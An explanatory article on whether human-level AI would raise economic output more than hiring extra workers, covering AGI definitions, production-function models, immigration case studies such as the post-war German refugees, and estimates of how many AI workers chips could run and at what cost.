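# Human-Level AI and the Economy: Would It Do More Than Adding Workers?

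## What it means to compare human-level AI with hiring staff

Human-level AI, which researchers often call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do what a person can do, though nobody has settled exactly which abilities that includes. Economists have started to study how it would affect output, wages and growth, and many begin by treating it as labour. Each running copy counts as a worker doing what a person would otherwise do, so a country that runs a million copies has in effect gained a million workers. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Part of that gap comes from disagreement about how closely, if at all, AI workers resemble extra staff.

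A firm with more orders than it can handle could hire ten people or run ten copies of an AI that does the same job just as well. If the copies cost as much as ten salaries, the firm's accounts look about the same either way, but the effect on the wider economy differs. The new hires mostly come from other employers, who lose what those people used to produce, so the country gains only the difference between their output in the new jobs and in the old ones. Running the AI copies takes no staff from other employers. If a copy costs only a tenth of a salary, the same budget pays for a hundred, and the firm has to find enough orders and enough of its managers' time to keep them all busy.

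*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) compares AI with the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Jason Furman chaired from 2013 to the start of 2017. The council had a staff of about 35, who write economic analysis for the president. Furman would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI systems of 2026 over 20 staff who have doctorates or are working toward them, and estimates that about ten people plus AI could now do most of what the 35 did. Smaller versions of this choice are already common. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers says that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

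### What counts as human-level

Some people who run AI companies think human-level AI is already here. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same after the release of GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a definition would help much. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he accepts very powerful AI but sees a continuum with no single point of arrival. The definition does matter for the comparison with hiring, though, because it determines what kind of worker the firm is getting.

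Definitions of human-level AI differ in which humans they use as the benchmark. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grades systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least their 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, sets a higher bar. Under its definition, AGI can do anything that at least one person can do, however obscure the skill, and can also do manual work by controlling a robot. No single person comes close to that. Even a system at the 50th percentile in every skilled trade would be unlike anyone a firm has ever hired, because it could do passable work as a tax lawyer, a chemist or any other skilled worker.

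Some economists consider AI beyond human level. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a conference whose speakers had to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase to mean millions of systems at or above the level of the world's brightest minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Ten copies working at 50 times human speed would put in the hours of 500 staff, without counting any difference in the quality of the work.

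Definitions also differ in how they treat physical ability. *A Definition of AGI* covers only cognitive skills, and the Morris scheme counts physical ability as a bonus. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines AGI by intellectual tasks and assumes that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after, though the same paper says such robots will probably take more than five years. A looser idea requires neither robots nor perfect performance. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reports that some researchers expect AI systems to work as "drop-in remote workers". A firm would give the system a login and a list of tasks, as it would a new employee working from home, and the system would start at once.

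Definitions of this sort concern ability and leave the price open. An AI that matches a good accountant but uses $1,000 of computing an hour is human-level at accounting, and hardly any accountant would lose work to it. At a dollar an hour the same system would upend the profession. (There are other ways to cut the subject, among them the four capability regimes of Imas, Koh and Legg, which rest on two thresholds that EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes as competence in individual tasks and coordination within firms.)

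The number of people Furman's old office would still need depends on how human-level AI is defined. As a junior staffer there in the 1990s, Furman tracked data, wrote short memos and drafted reports, and AI under senior direction "could easily do 95 percent" of the job. The other 5 percent was travelling with the boss, which once included replacing a stained tie. The chair's job is mostly meetings, testimony to Congress and briefing the president, and Furman thinks AI cannot do it. A drop-in remote worker would therefore cut the office from 35 people to about ten. An AI that meets Cunningham's definition could also brief the president and run errands on trips, so the office would need people only where somebody insisted on having a person.

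The same thing happens at the scale of a country. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research group, Matthew Barnett asked what would follow if AI could do all remote work and nothing else. Barnett had a language model sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. Only 13 percent of occupations had a top five tasks that could all be done remotely, so most jobs would lose some tasks and keep others. Automating the remote tasks would double US output under Barnett's most cautious assumptions and multiply it by more than ten under those Barnett considers more likely. AI that met Cunningham's definition would also do the remaining 66 percent of tasks. Human work would then no longer limit growth, which would continue until fixed inputs such as land, energy and minerals limited it.

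### What "much more" could mean

Economists distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. In an economy that grows 2 percent a year, if AI caused a one-time 10 percent rise in productivity, output would rise by 10 percent and then keep growing at 2 percent a year, staying 10 percent above its old path. If AI instead raised growth permanently from 2 to 3 percent, output would be about 10 percent above the old path after ten years and about 63 percent above it after fifty.

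Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects something close to a pure level effect. AI's boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Growth then returns to trend, except for a lasting gain of 0.04 points from shifts between industries. AI raises output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The other extreme is explosive growth, which Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined as a world economy growing 30 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent since 1900. At 30 percent, output doubles every two to three years.

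A one-time rise in the level of output is easy to confuse with a lasting rise in its growth rate while it is happening. If output rises tenfold over a decade, it grows 26 percent a year, even if growth then falls back to where it was. For this reason, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than double the current rate of about 2 percent in advanced economies, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent.

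| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Moll has bet that what the lower rows describe is out of reach for now. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The MacAskill side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a slump does not count. The MacAskill side would profit on average if the chance of such growth were above one in five, so they could take the bet without thinking it likely.

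### The formula behind the comparison

To get from ten copies in one firm to a figure for a whole country, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology. The textbook version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), and L is labour. A is technology, which determines how much output the same capital and labour yield. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, an increase of 59 percent. Output per worker falls by about a fifth because twice as many people share the same machines. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent.

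Korinek puts AI into such a formula by adding a term M for machines that can do human work: Y = A F(K, L + M), where F stands for any function of this type. In this equation, a copy of the AI counts the same as a hired worker, so doubling the workforce with AI raises output by 59 percent, just as doubling it with people would. Anyone who expects human-level AI to do much more has to explain the difference through changes in the formula's other terms or in the scale of M. M might grow far faster than any population does, A might rise because AI workers do research, or K might keep pace. Those who expect less usually dispute the assumption behind the plus sign, that an hour of AI labour replaces an hour of human labour in every use.

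Cunningham's argument depends on how fast M grows. The example starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of high-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030, and doubles them every year. Cunningham reckons that each doubling of the workforce raises output by a third. That is too low, since the formula gives 59 percent, rising towards 100 percent as capital catches up.

Labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the formula it equals the exponent on L, two-thirds, as long as employers pay workers what the last one hired adds to output. The actual US figure is about 60 percent. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI lowers it to 45 percent by 2030, while output ends up about a third higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group then earn about what they would have earned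 without AI, because 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 percent of the economy without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as proof that a falling share need not mean falling pay. That is true only of workers' total pay, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the same scenario.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. Barnett's Epoch AI analysis illustrates it with two industries. Farming became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the US economy. In industrial Britain, people bought so much more cloth as it got cheaper that the textile industry's share of the economy grew. An elasticity below 1 gives the farming pattern, in which the scarce input ends up limiting output, and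 one above 1 gives the textile pattern. Barnett's two results differ because of this number. With an elasticity of 0.5 between remote and other work, output about doubles even with hundreds of times more remote workers, while with an elasticity of 10 it grows more than tenfold. The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of exactly 1.

Returns to scale describe what happens to output when all inputs double. A second bakery with its own ovens and bakers makes as much bread as the first, so output doubles and returns are constant. The formula above has constant returns to capital and labour because its exponents add up to 1. If the larger population also includes twice as many people inventing better ovens, A rises too, so output more than doubles and returns are increasing. If the owner cannot manage two bakeries well and output less than doubles, returns are decreasing.

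### The two positions

Those who expect human-level AI to do far more than added workers base their case on speed and scale. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point to an AI workforce that expands quickly, a burst of automation, and increasing returns to scale, which would come back once labour can grow along with everything else. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's. Besiroglu, debating the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, added that growth has sped up on something like this scale before, with the spread of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Cunningham replies to the bottleneck objection that if a task still holds output back because only people can do it, then AI that can do every human task has not arrived yet. Cunningham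 is not much worried by slow adoption either, since even an economy that closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to its potential each year will grow fast if that potential keeps doubling.

The doubters mostly accept that AI will be very capable. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and say that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. But over the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable guess. For faster growth, they argue, several conditions must hold together. Automation must spread fast through the entire economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what AI makes instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, scarce materials or services valued for human contact. Somebody must buy the extra output, firms must invest to produce it, and AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy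 much of it. AI must also automate research well enough for technology itself to take off. Moll and Imas therefore deny that AI is like adding a million new workers to the economy. Charles Jones, in a 2026 article summarised by the Conversable Economist (2026) blog, likewise thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era" but expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

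## What hiring more people does to a firm and to an economy

Suppose a country's workforce grows by 10 percent, and the new workers are as skilled as the existing ones, while its machines, buildings and technology stay the same. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, output rises to 1.1^(2/3) times its old level, a gain of 6.6 percent. Each worker produces about 3 percent less because each has less equipment.

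The shortage of equipment does not last. Every machine now has more hands to work it and earns its owner 6.6 percent more, so owners buy more machines until capital has grown by 10 percent as well. Output is then 10 percent higher than at the start, and output per worker is back where it was. Starting from an output of 100, the income divides like this:

| | Before | 10% more workers, same capital | After capital catches up |
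|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 106.6 | 110 |
| Output per worker (start = 100) | 100 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Pay of the original workers | 66.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Pay of the new workers | 0 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Income of owners of capital | 33.3 | 35.5 | 36.7 |

While capital is fixed, the original workers lose 2.1 and the owners gain 2.2, so the two groups together gain 0.1. Nearly all the extra output goes to the newcomers as pay. The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) does the same calculation for immigration into the United States, with a labour share of 65 percent. In that calculation, 10 percent more workers lower wages by 3.5 percent and leave existing residents $19.9 billion better off as a group, about 0.1 percent of a $17.5 trillion economy. Both the fall in wages and the gain to existing residents disappear once capital has adjusted.

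If the newcomers are AI workers, their owners receive their pay, minus the cost of chips and electricity. A country that owns its AI workers could therefore keep a gain that would otherwise go to immigrants. How much it keeps depends on those costs.

### When an AI worker costs as much as a person

If an AI worker costs as much as a person, the gain may be close to nothing. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the likelihood of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. In the online discussion of the paper, Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, doubted that human-level AI at a human price would change much even if it arrived. AI companies could hire some of the millions of clever people who don't work on AI research, but they don't, so Sanders concluded that research is limited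 by how much companies will spend and not by a shortage of clever people. For this argument, human-level AI only has to match one capable person at desk work.

The textbook account of hiring supports Sanders. A firm keeps hiring as long as the next person would add more to its revenue than their salary. Say an analyst costs $100,000, and the firm has stopped at 100 analysts because the 101st would bring in slightly less than that. An AI analyst at the same price would be the 101st, so the firm has no reason to add it. The country would gain nothing from it either if the chips, power and buildings needed to run it cost as much as its work is worth.

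The argument works better for one firm than for a whole economy. AI companies could probably find a few thousand more researchers at today's pay, but to hire a million they would have to outbid banks, universities and hospitals, and salaries would rise. AI workers at a steady $100,000 would not get more expensive as firms hired more of them. Firms that bought more equipment and wanted more staff to go with it could keep adding AI workers past the point where rising wages would have stopped them from hiring more people.

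A fall in the price of labour makes a much bigger difference. The National Academies figures, read in reverse, imply that firms want about 10 percent more labour when its price falls by 3.5 percent. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with capital fixed, halving the price makes it worth hiring eight times as many workers, who together produce four times as much. The eightfold increase is not a realistic forecast, because orders and managers' time are limited. But the firm that had no use for an AI analyst at $100,000 might well want dozens at $50,000.

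Erich Grunewald, another participant in the discussion, replied to Sanders that an AI worker would be much better value than a person at the same price. It could work around the clock, which Grunewald estimated would make it three to four times as productive. It would also follow instructions, need no office and share its knowledge with other AI systems, and a firm could copy, hire or dismiss it almost immediately. Sanders had already agreed in part, saying AI workers would matter more than human ones because companies could copy and improve them quickly.

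Most of the gain Grunewald describes comes from a lower price per hour of work. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week. If "the same price" means $25 an hour, an AI that works all 168 hours costs about as much as four people, and the firm saves nothing. But if it means one person's salary, each hour of work costs about a quarter as much, and the hiring argument no longer supports Sanders's conclusion.

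Sanders answered that even a fourfold gain might not be path-breaking. Suppose AI research uses labour and capital in equal parts and has diminishing returns. Researchers of any kind would still have to wait for time on the chips to run their experiments. If both exponents in the Cobb-Douglas formula are one-half, four times the labour doubles research output, which is well short of fourfold but still a substantial gain. This calculation assumes that the lab spends no more on labour than before, though each dollar now buys four times as much. If its results stayed as valuable, the lab would do best to expand to 16 times the original labour on the same chips, which would produce four times the original research. Scarce capital does limit the gain, as Sanders argued, but the gain would be near zero only if labour were a much poorer substitute for chips than this formula assumes.

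### What happened when more workers arrived

Some firms have fewer workers than they want at the going wage, contrary to what the hiring argument supposes. The United States, for example, caps the number of H-2B visas, which let foreigners take seasonal jobs such as landscaping, seafood processing and hotel work. For the second half of 2022, employers asked for 136,555 workers to fill 33,000 places. The Department of Labor has processed applications in random order since a surge of them crashed its server in 2019, so whether a firm gets its workers depends largely on luck.

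Clemens and Lewis used this lottery as an experiment in *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*. According to the American Economic Association's *Winning the visa lottery* (2026), they surveyed 472 firms that had entered in 2021 and 2022, and registered their hypotheses and methods before any answers came in. Losing cut a firm's H-2B staff roughly in half. The firms that lost shrank instead of hiring more Americans. For example, a travelling carnival visited fewer cities, and a fishing business covered less of the salmon season.

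In the firms that could hire, 10 percent more H-2B workers raised revenue by about 2 percent and investment by 15 to 21 percent. H-2B workers are only part of a firm's staff, so the rise in revenue isn't directly comparable to the 6.6 percent in the formula. Profit rates also rose, as they should if an extra worker was already worth more than the wage. The rise in investment suggests that firms start buying equipment for new staff almost at once. The gain to the country may be smaller than the gain to the winners, since some of their new customers may have come from the losers. An AI worker at human cost would be valuable to firms like these if it could also do physical work such as gutting fish and mowing lawns.

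A much larger influx of labour came in the 1990s, when China, India and the former Soviet bloc joined the world market and its workforce grew from about 1.46 billion people to 2.93 billion. Freeman (2008) called this "the great doubling" in *The new global labor market*. China added 760 million workers, India 440 million and the former Soviet bloc 260 million, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The great doubling*.

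To explain what this might do to wages, Freeman imagined cloning the entire US workforce. Twice as many people would look for work at the same businesses, so wages would fall and unemployment would rise, unless the capital stock doubled too. The real newcomers brought little capital, because China and India were poor and much of Soviet industry was obsolete or too polluting to be worth anything. Freeman estimated that their arrival cut capital per worker in the world economy to 61 percent of what it would have been, which implies they brought about a fifth as much capital as the rest of the market already had. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, that drop lowers output per worker by 15 percent. Freeman expected capital per worker to take about three decades to recover, even with China saving 40 to 50 percent of its income.

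The effects on workers varied widely by place. The real earnings of urban workers in China more than doubled between 1990 and 2002. Clothing workers in Central America earned three to four times as much as those in China, and their union leaders reported that firms used the threat of moving to China to make them work extra hours for no extra pay.

The great doubling is poor evidence of how adding workers affects total output. As Freeman noted in The Globalist's *What Really Ails Europe and America*, these workers already existed, so the world did not suddenly gain the production of 1.46 billion people. Their countries were also reforming their economies, which makes it hard to attribute later growth to the added labour. The case is more useful for estimating how long capital takes to adjust. If the workforce doubles within about a decade, capital may need a generation to catch up.

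West Germany after the Second World War is a cleaner case, because the newcomers came from outside the country and had little say in where they lived. By 1950, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe had arrived, raising the population by almost 20 percent. The occupying powers sent them where there was housing, mostly in the countryside, because bombing had destroyed more than three-quarters of the housing in many cities. Refugees came to make up 40 percent of the population in some counties, while other counties took in hardly any.

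Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, compared how more than 500 counties fared afterwards. Income per head grew no faster in counties with many refugees up to 1950, but it did grow faster there from the 1960s to the 1980s. More new factories opened in those counties, partly because the refugees had no farmland and needed other work. Peters then fitted a growth model to the county results and estimated that the refugees had raised national income per head by about 12 percent after 25 years.

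In the simple formula, output per worker only returns to its old level. If Peters is right, a population 20 percent larger produced about 34 percent more, because productivity also rose by about 12 percent. The explanation is that a bigger market made it worthwhile to build factories and develop new products, and later firms could build on what earlier ones had learned. In the formula, the increase in L caused A to rise. Spread over 25 years, though, the 12 percent gain adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

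The county results relied on per capita figures that were calculated differently in different years, as Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) pointed out in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, a comment with the same title as the original. Peters had divided by population for 1935 and 1950, but for 1957 to 1974 had used a German statistic that adds twice the net number of commuters coming into a county to its population. When Ciccone and Nimczik divided by population throughout, most of the effects were too weak to tell from chance. They found a strong positive effect in both 1961 and 1970 when they divided instead by the number of people working in each county.

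Peters (2024) regretted the confusing label in *Update regarding data source*, but replied that the study had set out to measure output per worker and that the new counts of workers left its results essentially unchanged. Output per worker is the right measure for a comparison with AI workers. The timing is less certain, because the early figures for each county are taxable sales per resident and the later ones are closer to output per worker.

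*The Long-Run Effects of Immigration* (Ciccone and Nimczik, 2024) tested the same idea in another way. Until 1948 the French occupation zone of Germany kept most refugees out, while the neighbouring American zone let them in. The border between the two zones had never been a state border. Since 1950, population density has been over 20 percent higher just on the American side than just on the French side. Today output per worker is also 13 percent higher there, hourly wages are 8 percent higher and rents are 12 percent higher. Ciccone and Nimczik found no such economic gap before 1945, and neither a nearby motorway nor differences in schooling could explain today's gap.

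This makes it fairly likely that more people made these places more productive. The gain for a whole country is less certain, because a factory that opened in a crowded district might otherwise have opened in an emptier one, and the 12 percent national figure comes from a model. *The Long-Run Impact of Immigration on Local and Aggregate Productivity*, Peters's own summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, warns that West Germany was rebuilding after a war and that its manufacturing was expanding. Bigger markets may do less for an economy that is mostly services. The refugees were also customers for food, clothes and homes. AI workers buy nothing for themselves, so any such boost would have to come from spending by their owners and users.

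### Cheap workers over the internet

Employers can already hire people in low-wage countries over the internet, and so far this has not transformed rich economies. Cunningham used to argue at OpenAI that the demand for online labour gives a rough idea of what AI labour would be worth, and that this demand does not look enormous. Companies send some activities overseas, but these make up a small share of the economy. Output may not explode even if online workers cost nothing.

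Sanders made a similar point about robots in the 2023 discussion. Many people around the world would steer a robot for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. Sanders took this as a sign that robot bodies are not yet good enough for most jobs, a problem that better minds to control them would not solve.

Cunningham now thinks the comparison with online labour fails because of the quality of the work. Many people work entirely online and earn good money, so distance alone cannot make labour cheap. A freelancer on a one-week contract does not know the firm's customers or its software, and the client has to explain the task and check the result. If the freelancer charges $5 an hour, and every ten hours of work take up one hour of a manager who costs $60 an hour, the work costs the client $11 an hour. It would still cost $6 an hour if the freelancer worked for nothing, so even a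 free supply of such workers would not cause explosive growth.

The test has also been small, because cheap online workers could take only a small share of US jobs. In 2008 Freeman reported that digital work, the kind business experts expected to move abroad, made up about 10 percent of US employment. AI that can do all remote work could do more, about a third of tasks by Barnett's count.

Good pay for remote employees shows that one more is worth a lot at today's numbers, but not how much the hundred-millionth would be worth, so it does not prove that output would explode. The modest record of online labour is also weak evidence about what employers would do with unlimited skilled, reliable remote staff at a few dollars an hour, because they have never been able to hire them on those terms. That record is a better guide to AI workers that need as much instruction and checking as a stranger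 on a short contract.

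## How AI workers differ from hires in number, cost and growth

A hospital that wants ten more radiologists has to find ten people, each with many years of training. If an AI system could do the job, its makers would have to train it only once, and the hospital could then run ten copies, or a thousand if it had enough chips. Most arguments that AI workers would do more for the economy than hires start from this difference. They usually rest on the assumption that AI workers can fill any job, including physical ones, about as well as an average employee.

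Copying an AI system spreads its training cost over many workers. If a system costs $1 billion to train and a million copies are put to work, training costs $1,000 per copy, and each further copy costs only chips and power. A company can also test several systems and copy the best one, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. An employer hiring people has to choose among applicants who vary in ability and diligence. A company can also start and stop copies as needed. An accounting firm could run 5,000 of them in the week before the tax deadline and none the week after, when the chips would be used for someone else's work.

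Growth depends most on how fast the number of workers can rise. The number of trained people in a country depends on immigration and on births and schooling decades earlier. The number of AI workers depends on the number of chips and how many workers each chip can run, and both can change a lot in a year.

### Two early versions of the argument

The economist Robin Hanson announced a growth model built on this idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and set it out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, total labour is human labour plus the labour of machines clever enough to replace people. At first such machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers meanwhile help people do their jobs, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many intelligent machines as there is work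 for. In Hanson's example, growth then jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers insisted on people for some services, so that human labour kept a fifth of its old weight in production, the doubling time would be 27 months.

Hanson chose cautious numbers and even assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. But about nine-tenths of the 45 percent growth rate comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If prices halved every two and a half years, the same formula would give 37 percent. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3 percent, no faster than before the machines arrived. So in this version, growth is very fast only if workers can be built and keep getting cheaper.

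Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* illustrates the effect of copying workers with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies people. The copy immediately has all the original's skills, unlike a clone, who would start as a baby. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run all the experiments she has no time for.

In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year, and every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person. There are 110 people after a year and 121 after two, so output grows 10 percent a year even if nobody has a new idea. When Karnofsky adds new ideas to the example, growth speeds up until the economy might double every year or even every month. Karnofsky argues that real economies worked somewhat like this for most of history, since more food meant more surviving children. Then richer families began to have fewer children,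 and extra output made people richer instead of increasing the population.

### Why the returns to capital stop falling

A successful firm can hire more people, but this doesn't add anyone to the country's workforce. If it uses AI workers, it can add to the workforce by spending its earnings on chips to run more of them. Those workers raise output, which pays for more chips. AI companies already do this on a small scale, with investors covering part of the cost. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

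The Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3), shows what the loop changes. Suppose an economy invests a share s of its output in machines and buildings, and ignore wear and tear. Capital then grows at the rate

sY/K = sA (L/K)^(2/3)

If the number of workers L is fixed, this rate falls as capital K rises. With eight times the capital, it falls to a quarter of its original level, because each worker already has plenty of equipment and another machine adds little. Investment alone therefore cannot keep such an economy growing at a steady rate.

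Now suppose that investment can also buy AI workers at a cost of c each. Let W be the total value of machines and AI workers, and leave out the human workers, who soon become a small part of the total. Output is highest when a third of W goes into machines and two-thirds into AI workers, so that K = W/3 and L = 2W/(3c). Putting these into the formula gives

Y = A (W/3)^(1/3) (2W/3c)^(2/3) = 0.53 A c^(-2/3) W

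The exponents on W add up to 1, so output is a constant times W. Doubling W doubles both the machines and the workers, so each machine has as many workers as before. The growth rate is s × 0.53 A c^(-2/3), which does not fall as the economy gets richer. Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, A, times capital, K.

This result does not require AI workers to be perfect replacements for people. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) compares the rate at which capital could grow if labour never held it back with the rate at which technology makes workers more productive. The economy ends up growing at the slower of these two rates if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, and at the faster if it is above 1. Most estimates are well below 1, so AI would have to change how production works for the economy to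 grow at the faster rate. William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change, including a rising capital share and rising growth, and Trammell and Korinek report that he found the evidence was on balance against it. His work dates from 2021, so it is limited evidence about current AI.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

The growth rate in this model depends on the saving rate and the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put US figures into a version with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and no improvement in technology. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 prices for chips with the computing power of a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy has to invest about 20 percent of its output to grow that fast, which is a normal rate of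 investment for a Western country.

The same formula gives the saving needed at other costs:

| Cost of an AI worker | Share of output to invest for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 (a tenth of the estimate) | 4% |
| $15,000 (the estimate) | 20% |
| $115,000 (the estimate plus a $100,000 robot) | 83% |
| $150,000 (if the brain does ten times as much computing) | 100% |

The two lower rows are serious problems for the argument. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the higher estimate of the brain's computing power is right. They also left out robots, though they mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. Not every AI worker would need a body, and robots would get cheaper if factories made millions of them, but an economy in which AI does physical work would still have to buy a lot of robots.

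Wear and tear matters even more. The $15,000 estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would need replacing every year, but the main calculation treats this loss as negligible. In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu say that if capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. At that rate of loss, an economy that invested only 20 percent would not grow, because new investment would only replace what wore out.

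However, the cost of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a calculation based on 2023 prices becomes more favourable to explosive growth each year. A tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker makes the growth rate before wear and tear five times as high. Whether the loop produces explosive growth therefore depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker when human-level AI arrives, so a model calibrated to 2023 is not enough to settle the question.

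### A hundred million AI workers, doubling every year

Cunningham's example leaves saving aside and simply assumes that the 100 million AI workers double in number every year. If they all work in the United States alongside 170 million people, and capital stays fixed, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives these results:

| | AI workers | Output (start = 100) | Rise on the year before | Wage per person (start = 100) |
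|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI workers | 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| Year 1 | 100 million | 136 | 36% | 86 |
| Year 2 | 200 million | 168 | 23% | 77 |
| Year 3 | 400 million | 224 | 33% | 67 |
| Year 4 | 800 million | 319 | 43% | 56 |

Growth dips in the second year because another 100 million workers join a workforce that is already larger. Later, people are such a small share of the workforce that it nearly doubles each year, and growth approaches 59 percent. If capital kept pace with labour, yearly growth would instead be 59, 37, 54 and then 70 percent, and would approach 100 percent. Wages would not fall in that case.

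The truth would probably be somewhere in between. Freeman expected capital to take about three decades to catch up after the world's workforce doubled, and in this example the workforce more than quintuples in four years. But AI workers could speed this up by helping to build the missing factories.

Placing every AI worker in one country also makes the effect come sooner. The first 100 million would raise output by only 2 percent if they were spread across a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. But the speed of doubling matters much more than the starting number. If the doubling continued, world growth would still reach 30 percent in the seventh year, even with capital fixed.

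### How many workers a chip can run

The starting figure of 100 million depends on Cunningham's assumption that each high-end chip in 2030 can run one AI worker. The estimate of 100 million chips looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power in 2026 at about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. If that doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2028. However, some of the chips would be training new systems or running experiments and could not run workers at the same time.

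The number of workers per chip is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that in 2025 OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or roughly 15 per chip. The estimate divides the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5 produced in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number equivalent to a human working day. That second number can be calculated from the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, or from the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour.

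The 90 percent range runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, or about 0.8 to 625 per chip, so Cunningham's assumption is near the bottom. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, gives only about 100,000 workers, or one for every five chips. The token count also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and a system able to do every job might need much more computing for each hour of work. One worker per chip is a reasonable middle guess, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

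An AI worker that ran on a single chip would be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 to buy and another $30,000 in electricity over three years, which is $20,000 a year, or about $2.30 an hour if the chip runs day and night. Customers pay similar amounts. Epoch AI estimated that a software task that takes an engineer an hour, and costs $50 to $100 in pay, cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Epoch AI also found, across tests of mathematics, science and games, that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a year later a $5 task would cost about 40 cents.

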